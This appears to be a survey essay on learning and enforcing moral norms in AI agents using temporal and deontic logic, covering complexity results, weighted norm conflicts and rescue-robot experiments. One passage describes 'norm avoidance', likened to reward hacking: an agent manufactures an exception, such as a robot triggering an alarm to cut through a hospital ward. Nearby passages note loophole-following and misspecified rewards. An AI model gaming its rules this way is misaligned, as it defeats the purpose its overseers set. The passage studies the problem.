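A school that requires visitors to identify themselves shows why inferring a formula is hard. Signing the book, showing a badge and calling the office might each be enough, but the learner doesn't know which acts count. Every acceptable visit contains several acts, and one visit the school objected to contains none of these acts. The shortest rule of the form "eventually $a$ or $b$ or $c$" uses the smallest set of acts that includes at least one from every acceptable visit. Finding such a set is the hitting set problem, which is NP-complete,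 meaning that it is NP-hard but proposed solutions are quick to check. *Learning temporal formulas from examples is hard* (Mascle, Fijalkow and Lagarde, 2023) uses this correspondence in one of its proofs.

They also worked out which combinations of operators cause the difficulty, for formulas without negation or "until". With only two or three kinds of event, the problem is NP-complete if the formulas can combine

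- "next" with "and" or with "or",
- "eventually" with "and", or
- "always" with "or".

Without any of these pairs, the problem can be solved in polynomial time, but few interesting norms remain. When the number of possible acts is unlimited, combining "eventually" with "or", as in the rule about signing in, is also hard.

Bordais, Neider and Roy (2023), in *Learning Temporal Properties is NP-hard*, proved that learning formulas in full LTL is NP-hard. The sequences in their proof never change, so the difficulty there comes from choosing among propositions and has nothing to do with time. *The Complexity of Learning Temporal Properties* (2024) adds that learning formulas of computation tree logic, which describes branching futures, is at least as hard when the number of operators such as "and" and "until" is unlimited.

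These results are less discouraging for norm inference than they sound, because they concern the worst case and the search for the shortest formula. Neider and Roy explain that it is easy to write a formula that separates the examples by listing their differences, but such a formula is long and doesn't generalize. Mascle and colleagues show that the time for an exhaustive search grows only in proportion to the number and length of the recordings, though it grows exponentially with the length of the formula. A learner can therefore search thoroughly for a rule of four or five symbols in a very large set of recordings, but a rule as long as the consent norm may take too long to find even in a small set.

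The results don't favor reward functions either. A reward learner that has to discover which past events to track must also search, as Shehab and colleagues found when they looked for the smallest reward machine. None of the theorems makes up for missing evidence, because they assume that someone has already labeled the unacceptable sequences.

Neider and Roy describe several kinds of shortcut that researchers use in practice. Some programs search with general-purpose logic solvers and often guarantee the shortest formula. Others test huge numbers of formulas in parallel on graphics processors. Neural networks can handle large, error-filled datasets, but they offer no guarantees.

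### Who supplies the propositions

All of these methods start from propositions that someone else has chosen. Kasenberg and Scheutz gave their learner "the room is clean" and "the battery is dead". Shah and colleagues assume the learner knows every relevant proposition and can tell from the state of the table when each is true. A different list would lead to different rules from the same recordings.

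The choice of propositions can determine much of what a moral norm requires. In the shop rule, "outside with unpaid goods" is already an interpretation, since a camera records only a person, a mug and a door. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) describes this step using the philosopher John Searle's idea of constitutive norms, which specify what counts as what. Taking an item and leaving without paying counts as stealing, unless the person is the manager of the store. Such rules have to be written or learned before a learner can consider "never steal", and disagreements about a norm are often about what counts. People who all accept $G\,\neg\text{steal}$ may still argue over whether taking food from a supermarket's bins is stealing.

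Labeling errors also add up. Suppose a detector wrongly reports unpaid goods at 1% of steps. Over visits of 30 steps, about 26% of honest visits would contain at least one false report and so would seem to break the rule. A method that requires every recording to satisfy the formula would then reject the correct formula. Tolerating exceptions might keep it, but would also make real thefts harder to detect.

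Kasenberg and colleagues suggest that neural networks could extract propositions from raw sensor data, especially in combination with spoken instruction, but warn that this may make the system harder to interpret. A formula such as $G\,\neg x_{17}$ is short and precise, but people can't object to it until they know what $x_{17}$ stands for.

Inferring norms from language is more direct, because people have already put many norms into words. Neider and Roy trace attempts to translate English into LTL, beginning with early parsers, followed by neural networks trained on pairs of sentences and formulas, and then large language models. They consider the language models promising but report no accuracy figures for them.

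A written rule has an advantage over a recording of conduct, because a community that writes a rule down usually demands that people follow it. But a translator still has to resolve ambiguities in the wording. "Help the patient once she has agreed" could mean a single act of help, $G(\text{agrees} \rightarrow X\,\text{help})$, or help that continues until she changes her mind. Recorded conduct could then help the translator choose between these two readings, which is much easier than finding one formula among trillions.

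### The Pinocchio pipeline

Alcaraz's doctoral thesis, presented in Luxembourg in March 2026, shows how far researchers have got in building this into a complete system. It treats Pinocchio as an agent that will do anything for a reward, and Jiminy Cricket as an adviser that represents other people's views of what is right.

In the resulting system, called π-NoCCHIO, a reinforcement learning agent performs a task such as driving a taxi. Advisers represent different parties, which might include the user, the manufacturer and the police. Each adviser has arguments about whether a norm, such as a ban on speeding or on stopping while on the road, applies in the current situation. A reasoning program evaluates the arguments to determine whether the agent has violated a norm, and the agent learns from the results to comply while still doing its task. The norms are explicit obligations, permissions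 and prohibitions, so the system includes the notion of "ought" that LTL lacks.

The pipeline does not infer the norms, although the thesis describes it as end-to-end. Users have to supply them, with the help of a review of the available methods. The system does learn exceptions from data on behavior. For example, taking an injured passenger to a hospital might defeat the norm against speeding, and a nearby school might restore it. The learning algorithm, ARIA, arranges such reasons in a graph that people can inspect. Alcaraz measured its accuracy on standard classification datasets, so the tests don't show how well it would recover the exceptions to a moral norm from people's behavior. The system also assumes that each state comes with correct labels.

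This division of labor is sensible because most communities can say what their main norms are, but the exceptions are often too numerous to write down. Learning only the exceptions also avoids the enormous search for a formula. But it gives up the original hope that a machine could learn what people forbid by watching them.

Readable exceptions create a problem that Alcaraz calls norm avoidance and compares to reward hacking. An agent that has learned what makes a norm inapplicable can bring those circumstances about. For example, a delivery robot that may enter a hospital ward only in an emergency could set off the alarm so that it can take the shortest route through the ward. Its trajectory would satisfy both the rule and its exception, so a learner that checked it against the formula would find a violation cost of zero.

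## Broken norms, conflicting norms and the return of weights

A nurse has promised to stay with a frightened patient when an alarm goes off in the next room. She must either break her promise or neglect the other patient. Both norms may be in force on the ward, but her conduct can't satisfy both. A learner that keeps only formulas true of all the conduct it observes will therefore discard at least one of them. It will also discard any norm that it observes someone breaking, even when no other norm conflicts with it.

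Philosophers call such duties prima facie oughts. As *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* (2025) explains, they carry some weight, but stronger moral considerations can override them. A formula of linear temporal logic (LTL) has no weight, so a machine that has only formulas can't determine which one should be overridden.

### A robot with four norms

Logic alone is a poor way to handle conflicting norms. In standard deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, two obligations that cannot both be met imply that everything is obligatory. Planning to maximize the chance of obeying every norm doesn't help either, because when norms conflict, that chance is zero whatever the agent does.

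Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, let the agent suspend norms at a price. Each norm consists of an LTL formula and a weight $w_i$. At every step, besides its ordinary action, the agent decides for each norm whether to keep or suspend it. Suspending a norm leaves its automaton where it was. The agent looks for the policy with the lowest expected value of

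$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\sum_i w_i\,x_{i,t},$$

where $x_{i,t}$ is 1 if the agent suspends norm $i$ at step $t$ and 0 otherwise. This is the violation cost from norm inference, with a weight for each norm.

They tested the planner on a simulated vacuum robot in a home with two rooms and one person. The robot's norms were to keep the rooms clean (weight 1), not to talk to people while they are speaking (weight 5), to avoid damage to itself (weight 200) and to keep people from injury (weight 40,000). The discount factor was 0.99.

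Even with only the cleaning norm, the robot could not always comply, because the person kept making messes and the battery kept running down. It occasionally suspended the norm to recharge, which was better than running out of power and having to suspend it forever. In the other scenarios, norms conflicted with one another.

| Situation | What the robot did | Violation cost | Main alternative | Violation cost |
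|---|---|---|---|---|
| A puddle that would damage the robot evaporates in three steps | Waited | 2.97 | Vacuum it up | 200 |
| Broken glass, and no way to warn the person | Vacuumed it up, despite the damage | 200 | Leave it for even one step | At least 5,001 |
| Broken glass, and the person is on the phone | Interrupted to warn them, then left the glass there | 103.96 | Vacuum it up | 200 |

The choices look reasonable, though the last one depends on an arbitrary discount factor. Because this factor shrinks later violations, leaving the glass on the floor forever has a total penalty of only 100. With a factor of 0.996, the penalty would be 250, and the robot would damage itself to clean up. Kasenberg and Scheutz acknowledge that discounting the wrongness of future violations is debatable.

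### Inferring the weights

The planner needs people to supply both the formulas and the weights. In 2018, Kasenberg and Scheutz reversed the problem and inferred the weights from demonstrations, with the formulas still given. Their method looks for the weights that minimize the relative entropy between the observed conduct and the conduct of an agent that follows the weighted norms. For a single situation, relative entropy is

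$$D(w)=\sum_a \hat\pi(a)\,\ln\frac{\hat\pi(a)}{\pi_w(a)},$$

where $\hat\pi(a)$ is the share of demonstrators who take action $a$ and $\pi_w(a)$ is the share that the weights predict. It is zero when the two match and grows as they diverge.

Suppose ten demonstrators face the glass and the phone call, and nine give a warning while one vacuums. The learner knows every weight except the one for damage, $w_d$, and assumes noisy choice. The odds of a warning are $e^{\beta(w_d-103.96)}$ to 1, which match the observed 9 to 1 when $\beta(w_d-103.96)$ is about 2.2. The best-fitting $w_d$ is therefore about 126 if $\beta$ is 0.1, and about 324 if $\beta$ is 0.01. If all ten give a warning, there is no best weight, because a larger one always fits slightly better.

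So the inferred weight, like an inferred reward, depends on how rational the learner assumes people to be. Demonstrators may also make trade-offs they would not defend. *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* points out that people often respond to a conflict by intuition and struggle to override that response even when they deliberate. A learner that fits weights to these intuitive responses will reproduce them.

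Scheutz and Little report in *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning* that this approach had formal guarantees but was feasible only in small domains. They report the same of a related method that also searched for a small set of norms to go with the weights.

### A reward by another name

Minimizing the expected weighted sum of violations seems no different from maximizing a reward. Suppose the state includes the current node of each norm's automaton, and the reward for a step is $-\sum_i w_i x_i$. This reward is Markovian, and maximizing it is the same as minimizing the weighted sum of violations. Inferring the weights is then inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) with known features and a larger set of states.

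The equivalence is exact for prohibitions, but formulas with "eventually" need a further requirement. An agent with the norm "eventually apologize" could put off the apology forever without ever suspending the norm, and so never incur a penalty. Kasenberg and Scheutz's planner prevents this by directing the agent to parts of the environment where it can go on to satisfy the formulas, a requirement that the weighted sum doesn't include.

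The weights bring back the trouble with penalties. They don't give avoiding injury strict priority, even though the penalty for a certain, immediate injury is 40,000, more than the total of 20,600 for breaking the other three norms forever. The penalty for an injury 600 steps away is only about 96, and the expected penalty for a 0.2% chance of an immediate injury is 80. Both are less than the 100 for leaving the rooms dirty from now on. Kasenberg and Scheutz mention a strict ranking of norms as an alternative, but it would have the problems with risk that lexical priority always has.

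Defenders of norm inference can point to three remaining differences: people can read the rules, the rule itself determines what to remember, and the rules carry over to new settings.

Like Arnold and colleagues, Scheutz and Little value readable norms because an agent can cite them to justify what it did, even in a conflict. The vacuum robot could explain that it interrupted the call because someone might otherwise have been hurt. This advantage is real but applies only to the formulas. The robot ranks injury above interruption because the two norms have weights of 40,000 and 5, and nobody can argue with those numbers as they could with a reason. Readable rules can also be wrong. In Kasenberg and Scheutz's earlier cleaning test, where the learner had to find the formula itself, it returned short, clear rules that were not the demonstrator's.

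The claim about memory holds against standard IRL but is weaker against reward machines, whose memory Shehab and colleagues inferred from conduct. Deriving memory from the rules also takes a lot of computation. Each norm can be kept or suspended at each step, so four norms allow 16 combinations and 20 norms allow more than a million, before counting the nodes of their automata. Kasenberg and Scheutz say their approach quickly becomes intractable even for moderately sized sets of norms.

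Weights do the most harm when a norm is transferred to a new situation. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues' rule about lava and chargers needed no change when a charger disappeared, but it had no weight. Suppose a learner sees only the puddle, where the demonstrator waits and takes a penalty of 2.97. Any weight above 2.97 for damage explains this, so the learner might settle on 5 when the true weight is 200. In the home with the broken glass and the phone call, a robot with a weight of 5 would have the right formula but would still wrongly vacuum up the glass, taking the penalty of 5, and never give the warning.

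Weighted norms leave far less to infer than an unrestricted reward function, which has a separate number for every action in every state. With four norms, the learner has to find only three ratios. This makes its task much easier if the list of norms is right. But IRL would gain just as much from using the same four norms as features, so the advantage comes from someone having already chosen the norms.

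### What to do after a breach

Weights determine which norm takes priority in a conflict, but they don't supply the "ought" that LTL lacks. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2024) gives the example of an agent that ought to keep a medicine cabinet full and, if it isn't full, ought to place an order next. The duty to order is a contrary-to-duty obligation, which applies when someone has violated another obligation.

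A direct translation into LTL is

$$G\,\text{full}\;\wedge\;G(\neg\text{full}\rightarrow X\,\text{order}).$$

This is logically equivalent to $G\,\text{full}$ alone. If the cabinet is always full, the duty to order never applies. If it is ever empty, which is the case the duty was written for, the whole formula is false whether or not anyone places an order.

Kasenberg and Scheutz's planner can avoid this if a designer enters the two clauses as separate norms with separate weights. An empty cabinet then breaks only one of them, so the agent still has a reason to order, which a single formula can't provide. A learner would still have to see an empty cabinet to find the second norm, and the better people follow the first, the less often the cabinet is empty.

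Permission is harder. Governatori (2014), in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, argues that LTL may be unsuitable for real norms, using a fictional privacy act with three sections:

- Collecting personal information is forbidden without a court order.
- Destroying illegally collected personal information before looking at it is a defense.
- Collecting medical information is forbidden unless the collector is permitted to collect personal information.

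A company with no court order collects personal and medical information, then destroys the personal information unread. Destroying it excuses the breach of collecting it. But the company never had permission to collect personal information, so collecting the medical information was illegal. About a dozen legal professionals, from company lawyers to high court judges, agreed without hesitation.

Governatori translates "forbidden" as "never happens". Since a permitted act is one that is not forbidden, "permitted" becomes "eventually happens". The link between the two kinds of information then becomes two claims about events. If the company never collects personal information, it never collects medical information, and if it ever collects personal information, it also collects medical information at some point. The company collected both, so it satisfies the formulas and counts as compliant.

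Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, reply that the fault lies in this translation and not in LTL. Permission to do something doesn't mean that it will happen. Let $A$ stand for collecting personal information, $B$ for destroying it, $C$ for having a court order and $D$ for collecting medical information. With $\vee$ for "or", the violating sequences are exactly those that satisfy

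$$F\big(\neg C\wedge(D\vee(A\wedge\neg F B))\big).$$

One further formula covers the fully compliant sequences, and another covers those whose only breaches are excused. Every sequence falls into one of these two groups or satisfies the formula above. The company's conduct satisfies the formula above, as it should.

Alechina and colleagues are right that LTL can correctly separate legal sequences from illegal ones. Governatori had already conceded that the example defeats only one formalization. His remaining objection is that people must work out which sequences are legal before writing formulas to match. This matters a good deal for norm inference. The formula for violations contains no permission, because someone has replaced "permitted to collect" with the condition that grants the permission. Nothing in the three formulas marks one as describing the law-abiding and another as describing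 offenders, so a learner would need recordings that already carry those labels.

### Obligations derived from utilities

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas add an operator for "ought" and interpret it in Markov decision processes (MDPs). They write $\otimes[\alpha\ \text{cstit}: A]$ for "agent $\alpha$ ought to see to it that $A$", and define it as true when every optimal action guarantees $A$. A strategic version, *s-stit*, requires that every optimal policy guarantee $A$. A contrary-to-duty obligation then has the form

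$$\big(\otimes[\alpha\ \text{s-stit}: A]\wedge\neg A\big)\rightarrow\otimes[\alpha\ \text{s-stit}: X B].$$

This formula doesn't collapse as the LTL version did, since "ought to ensure $A$" can be true while $A$ is false.

They checked such a formula on a simulated drone whose moves succeed 70% of the time in high wind. A high reward at a checkpoint gave the drone a duty to be there at the next step with probability at least 0.7. When they forced it north, toward a playground, it gained a new duty to return to its starting point with probability at least 0.6, so that it could try again.

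The drone has these duties only because of its rewards, since an obligation in this logic is whatever the best policy guarantees. This definition is awkward in another of their experiments, where the drone carries hazardous material to a hospital and the policy with the most reward almost always takes it over the playground. By the definition, the drone has no duty to avoid the playground, so the designers had to impose one from outside, requiring a probability of at least 0.75 of staying away. An algorithm then adjusted the policy until it complied, which lowered its expected utility from 142 to almost 120.

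Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, treat this as a problem with two rewards. The explicit reward encodes the agent's mission. The other, $R_d$, is implicit, and the obligation is whatever maximizes it. The agent looks for the policy that best serves the mission among those that are optimal for $R_d$. Nobody ever writes $R_d$ down, however, and the algorithm works directly with a formula $\phi$:

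$$\max_{\pi}\;V_\pi(s_0)\quad\text{subject to}\quad s_0\models_\pi\phi,$$

where $s_0\models_\pi\phi$ means that the formula holds at the start if the agent follows $\pi$.

Makarova and Abbas see a difficulty in this. Earlier results show that some LTL requirements cannot be expressed by a Markovian reward, and Makarova and Abbas suspect the same of their own formulas, which can include probabilities. If so, $R_d$ would have to assign values to whole histories. That would require a criterion for which histories deserve high values, and the natural criterion is a logical formula. Obligations would then depend on utilities that depend on a statement of the obligations. They say this seems to remove the need for a deontic utility, contrary to the basic premise of their logic.

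The circularity matters for the whole dispute. If obligations come from utilities, the logic is a notation for reward maximization. If they come from the formula, the logic can check and enforce a norm, but somebody has to supply the norm.

The algorithm starts from a policy that satisfies the formula and improves it one state at a time, considering only actions that keep the chance of compliance high enough. Makarova and Abbas prove that it reaches a policy that no single permitted change can improve. That policy was the best compliant one in a four-state world, but not in a six-state grid where a robot had to reach a goal without entering a hazard. Adding random exploration led to the best policy in at most 42 of 100 runs. Their method does not yet handle conflicts between norms.

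Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, gives the logic a smaller role. A theorem prover checks whether an action violates a set of norms in the current state, and the learning agent receives a punishment if it does. The logic is defeasible, meaning that exceptions can override its rules. Neufeld treats compliance as a separate objective from the task and reports that the approach works whatever the size of the punishment, which avoids having to search for the right one. The norms again come from people.

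### The letter and the spirit

Even an agent with an "ought" operator and a complete list of exceptions can follow a norm stupidly. Arnold and Scheutz, in *Understanding the spirit of a norm*, argue that rigid interpretation often misses the spirit of a norm, and that data-driven techniques such as reinforcement learning can't adequately capture it. They propose combining those techniques with common-sense inference.

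When the vacuum robot interrupts the phone call to warn about broken glass, the planner records a violation with a weight of 5. Most people would think that the rule against interrupting was never meant for such a case, not that the robot had broken it and been forgiven. The distinction matters in practice because someone who overrides a duty for a good reason may still owe an apology, like the nurse who breaks her promise, while someone to whom the rule doesn't apply owes nothing. A single weight can't represent this difference, since the agent does the same thing at the time in both cases.

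A robot could also make the opposite mistake, following the norm's wording but defeating its purpose. The norm forbids only talking, so a robot that waved its brush in front of the caller's face would still comply. Observing people's conduct is of little help here, because people who respect the spirit of a rule rarely use its loopholes. But a person can explain what the rule is for, and a learner that knew this could work out both cases.

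### Five rescue robots

*Moral Rebel Agents* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, September 2026) compares five ways of handling a conflict between an assigned task and other moral demands. A rescue vehicle on a 20-by-20 grid has orders to save one particular person out of five. It can carry two people, and anyone it hasn't picked up within 45 units of time is lost. A norm forbids the vehicle from entering five hazard zones of 16 cells each, though it is physically able to enter them.

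- The amoral agent carries out the assignment and ignores everything else.
- The utilitarian agent turns aside for anyone within five cells if its utility formula favors doing so.
- The deontic agent carries out the assignment but avoids hazard zones.
- The utilitarian-deontic agent turns aside for others and avoids hazard zones.
- The dutiful agent does the same, but turns aside only if it can still reach the assigned person in time, and at most once per mission.

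Each agent ran through the same 1,000 random scenarios twice. In one condition, entering a hazard cell took five extra units of time. In the other, it took none, so the norm was the only reason to stay out.

| Agent | Assigned person saved (hazards take no extra time) | Enters hazard zones |
|---|---|---|
| Amoral | 100% | Yes |
| Utilitarian | 63.3% | Yes |
| Deontic | 81.1% | No |
| Utilitarian-deontic | 50.7% | No |
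| Dutiful | 81.1% | No |

When hazards did take extra time, the amoral agent saved the assigned person in 72.6% of scenarios, compared with 81.3% for the deontic agent and 81.2% for the dutiful one. Obeying the norm was also good planning in that condition. Removing the delay was a sensible control because it separates the norm's moral effect from its practical one.

Muñoz-Avila and colleagues conclude that keeping commitments is a distinct part of moral decision-making. The dutiful agent saves the assigned person far more often than the utilitarian-deontic one. But it also saves more people altogether, 1.54 per scenario against 1.36, which a true utilitarian would want as well. This is probably because the utility formula covers only outcomes up to the moment when the vehicle picks up the extra person. It adds 50 points for having someone on board and leaves out a death that the delay causes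 later. The experiment therefore compares commitment with short-sighted calculation, and an agent that planned the whole mission might not need the separate rule.

None of the designs resolves the conflict between obeying the norm and saving a life. With no time penalty, the deontic and dutiful agents fail to save the assigned person in about 19% of scenarios, while the amoral agent never fails. Hazard zones cover up to 20% of the grid, so many of the people left unsaved were probably inside one. Most people would want an agent to break the norm when someone's life depends on it, but the dutiful agent cannot weigh one against the other.

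### Who supplies the norms

Muñoz-Avila and colleagues wrote by hand the norm and all the rules for departing from the assignment, as is typical of systems that handle conflicts and breaches.

The robot in Dargasz's *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) comes closer to learning norms. It has to deliver a package across a narrow bridge, and it reasons with default rules, which link a fact to an obligation unless a stronger reason overrides it. For example, it has a reason to rescue anyone in the water and a reason not to push anyone off the bridge. If the robot ignores a drowning person, a moral judge tells it that it had a reason to help, and it adds a rule to that effect. Similar corrections teach it which obligation takes priority when two conflict.

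This approach uses reasons where the other systems use weights, and it learns from negative feedback, which recordings of conduct lack. But the judge in the experiments was a program with its own fixed rules, so the tests show that the robot can learn a moral view that someone has already written down. That view need not be good. Dargasz suggests that a robot that pushes one person off the bridge to save another from drowning could be reasoning soundly if it had learned to prioritize the rescue, which a defender of side constraints would deny.

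The robot also has to turn each obligation into behavior. For the prohibition on pushing, a filter can block the forbidden moves. A rescue takes many steps, so the robot learns it by reinforcement, and someone has to choose a reward. Dargasz lists finding the right reward function for an obligation among the open problems. If the robot earns a point for each rescue, it has no reason to warn people away from the edge, because each fall it prevents removes a chance to earn a point. A penalty for each moment someone spends in the water would remove that problem, but the robot might then block the bridge to keep everyone off it. Many different rewards are compatible with the obligation to rescue people who fall in, just as many norms are compatible with a single reward.

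| System | What people supply | What the system learns about norms |
|---|---|---|
| Kasenberg and Scheutz, planner | Formulas and weights | Nothing |
| Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2018 inference | Formulas | Weights, from demonstrations |
| Shea-Blymyer and Abbas | Rewards and obligations | Nothing |
| Makarova and Abbas | Rewards and obligations | Nothing |
| Neufeld | Norms | Nothing |
| Muñoz-Avila and colleagues | Norms and rules for departing from the task | Nothing |
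| Dargasz | Relevant facts and a judge | Reasons and priorities, from corrections |
| Scheutz and Little | Demonstrators who always comply | Obligations and permissions, from demonstrations |

Only Scheutz and Little's system learns obligations from conduct alone. If every demonstrator takes the same action in a given state, the system marks it as obligatory. If they take different actions, it marks them all as permitted. It treats everything else as forbidden. It can also form more general rules from what the demonstrations have in common. In a simulated supermarket, for example, it would conclude that a shopper must at some point have a basket and at some point have paid.

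They report that an agent limited in this way learned its shopping task faster than standard methods and violated no norms. The restriction is useful for a robot that should take no chances, but it is much too strict as an account of the shop's norms. Scheutz and Little recognize this when they note that a supposedly obligatory action may simply be the best one available. The rule about paying is a norm, while the rule about the basket is a convenience that a customer buying one apple can ignore. The system treats both as obligatory because all the shoppers it observed followed both.
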